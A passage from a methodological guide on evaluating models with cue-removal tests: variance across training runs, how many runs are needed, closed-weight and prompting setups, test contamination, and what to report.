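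The variation can also be much larger on a changed test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that required them to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found a milder version of this pattern over a wider set of such sentences. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 0.02 points on the original test and 1.97 on the changed one. These are old models, and the recent studies above did not report an original and a changed test side by side.

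McCoy and colleagues' result also applies to the zero-shot score. If the claim is about the pretrained model rather than one fine-tuned copy, the experimenter should repeat the original fine-tuning as well as the adaptation. Otherwise, the 61% may come from an unusually bad copy.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each model needs in a comparison:

runs per model ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

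where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4, a difference of 5 points takes 14 runs per model. The 22 points between the invented model and its control would take only one, but then the experimenter would have no way to estimate σ. With five runs of each and the same spread, the interval for the difference is 22 ± 5.8 points, which is more than enough.

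The estimate of σ is rough. Five runs with an observed standard deviation of 4 points are compatible with a true value from 2.4 to 11.5. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the observed variance of one training method was 71 times that of another after three runs of each. The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each and to 1.2 after six.

AQLoRA also found that three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the hardware's calculations were not exactly repeatable. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't make a result reproducible, and experiments still need repeated runs even when the seed is reported.

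When repeated runs would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes little extra compute and gives some idea of the noise, but it would probably miss a problem like the one in the Greek experiment, where one run in three ended up 8 points lower.

### When the weights are closed

Many of the strongest models are available only through a provider's interface. If the provider offers fine-tuning, the experimenter can still run most of the invented test by uploading the 20,000 original photographs and then the 100 pasted ones. The nested budgets, the shuffled labels and the final test work as before. But the provider may not disclose the training method or let customers choose the learning rate, the stopping point or the seed. If the model then fails to adapt, the settings may have been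 unsuitable, so the failure is weak evidence about the model itself.

Prompting alone involves no original fine-tuning to undo, so the closest equivalent is to put original examples in the prompt, with every cat indoors and every dog outdoors, and score the model on both tests. The experimenter then adds pasted examples to the prompt and scores the model again. This shows whether examples can make the model use the shortcut and then stop using it. Because the weights stay the same, the results are good evidence of what the model can do when prompted, but little evidence of how easily it would learn from further training.

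The choice and order of the examples now cause random variation, as the seed did, so the experimenter should average over several random selections. The prompt's wording also affects the error rate, and an unsuitable prompt can make a model appear to lack an ability it has. Hoque and Hossain got an error rate of 9.2% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B when they asked for an explanation before the answer, and 5.0% when they asked for the answer first. With the answer first, the 3-billion-parameter version had an error rate of 8.2%, lower than the larger model's with the explanation first.

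Trying many prompts and reporting the best one is a form of tuning, so the labels used to choose that prompt count toward the budget. In "True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models", prompts chosen using only the available examples were barely better than prompts chosen at random, and much worse than prompts chosen using extra labelled data.

The most serious loss with a closed model is the control model that never had the ability, because outsiders can't remove animals from the pretraining data. An older model from the same provider or an invented task, such as telling apart two kinds of imaginary creature, can serve as a substitute. If the model learns the imaginary creatures just as quickly from 100 examples, its fast recovery on cats and dogs isn't evidence that it had the ability before. The experimenter should also use a dated version of the model and run all the conditions close together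 in time, in case the provider changes it.

### What a fresh test can guarantee

Outsiders seldom know what a closed model trained on, so they can't rule out that it has seen the test items. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers an evaluator who sees only the model's answers to labelled items that may have been in its training data. Talwar proves that this evaluator can accurately estimate the model's accuracy only if a small number of inputs make up nearly all of what the model will receive. This might be true of a transit company's chatbot, which gets the same few questions repeatedly, but it isn't true of a model that receives photographs, which almost never repeat.

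The proof uses two models that give the same answers on every item in the sample but differ everywhere else. The evaluator can't tell from those answers which model has learned the task and which has memorised the sample. Fresh labelled items solve this problem however the model was trained. For the invented test, that means taking new photographs instead of downloading old ones. The number of items needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the error takes four times as many.

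The theory doesn't show how far the result of one cue-removal test generalises. It assumes a single, fixed distribution of inputs, and Talwar explicitly leaves out distribution shift and whether a test measures the intended ability. A thousand fresh pasted photographs give a reliable estimate of accuracy on pasted photographs of the same kind. The model could still fail on cats at night, and adding daytime photographs wouldn't reveal this. The evidence extends to unedited photographs only because the experimenter collected some for the final test.

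### What to report

A report of the invented test should include:

1. The task, the cue and how the experimenter removed it, with people's accuracy on the changed items.
2. All four scores for the model and for the control, along with chance and the oracle's score.
3. The curve over several budgets, counting tuning labels, training steps and the number of settings tried.
4. The data used for every choice of settings, and whether any of it came from the changed version.
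5. The number of paired items lost and gained, with an interval for the drop.
6. The score of every training run, and which stages of training each run repeated.
7. The results of the other controls, and of the final test on the version kept aside.
8. For a closed model, its exact version, the dates of the test and all the prompts tried.
9. The result that would count against the claim, written down before the first adaptation run.

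If the invented model could already recognise cats and dogs before adaptation, it should need fewer examples than the control and clearly outperform it at small budgets. If both models had reached 88% with 100 photographs, the recovery would not have been evidence of this earlier ability, because 100 photographs would have been enough to teach the task to a model that had never seen an animal in pretraining. Both models finishing at about 66% would have refuted the claim of an earlier ability, provided that the oracle still scored 93%, the invented model had learned its 100 adaptation photographs, and other reasonable learning rates did no better.
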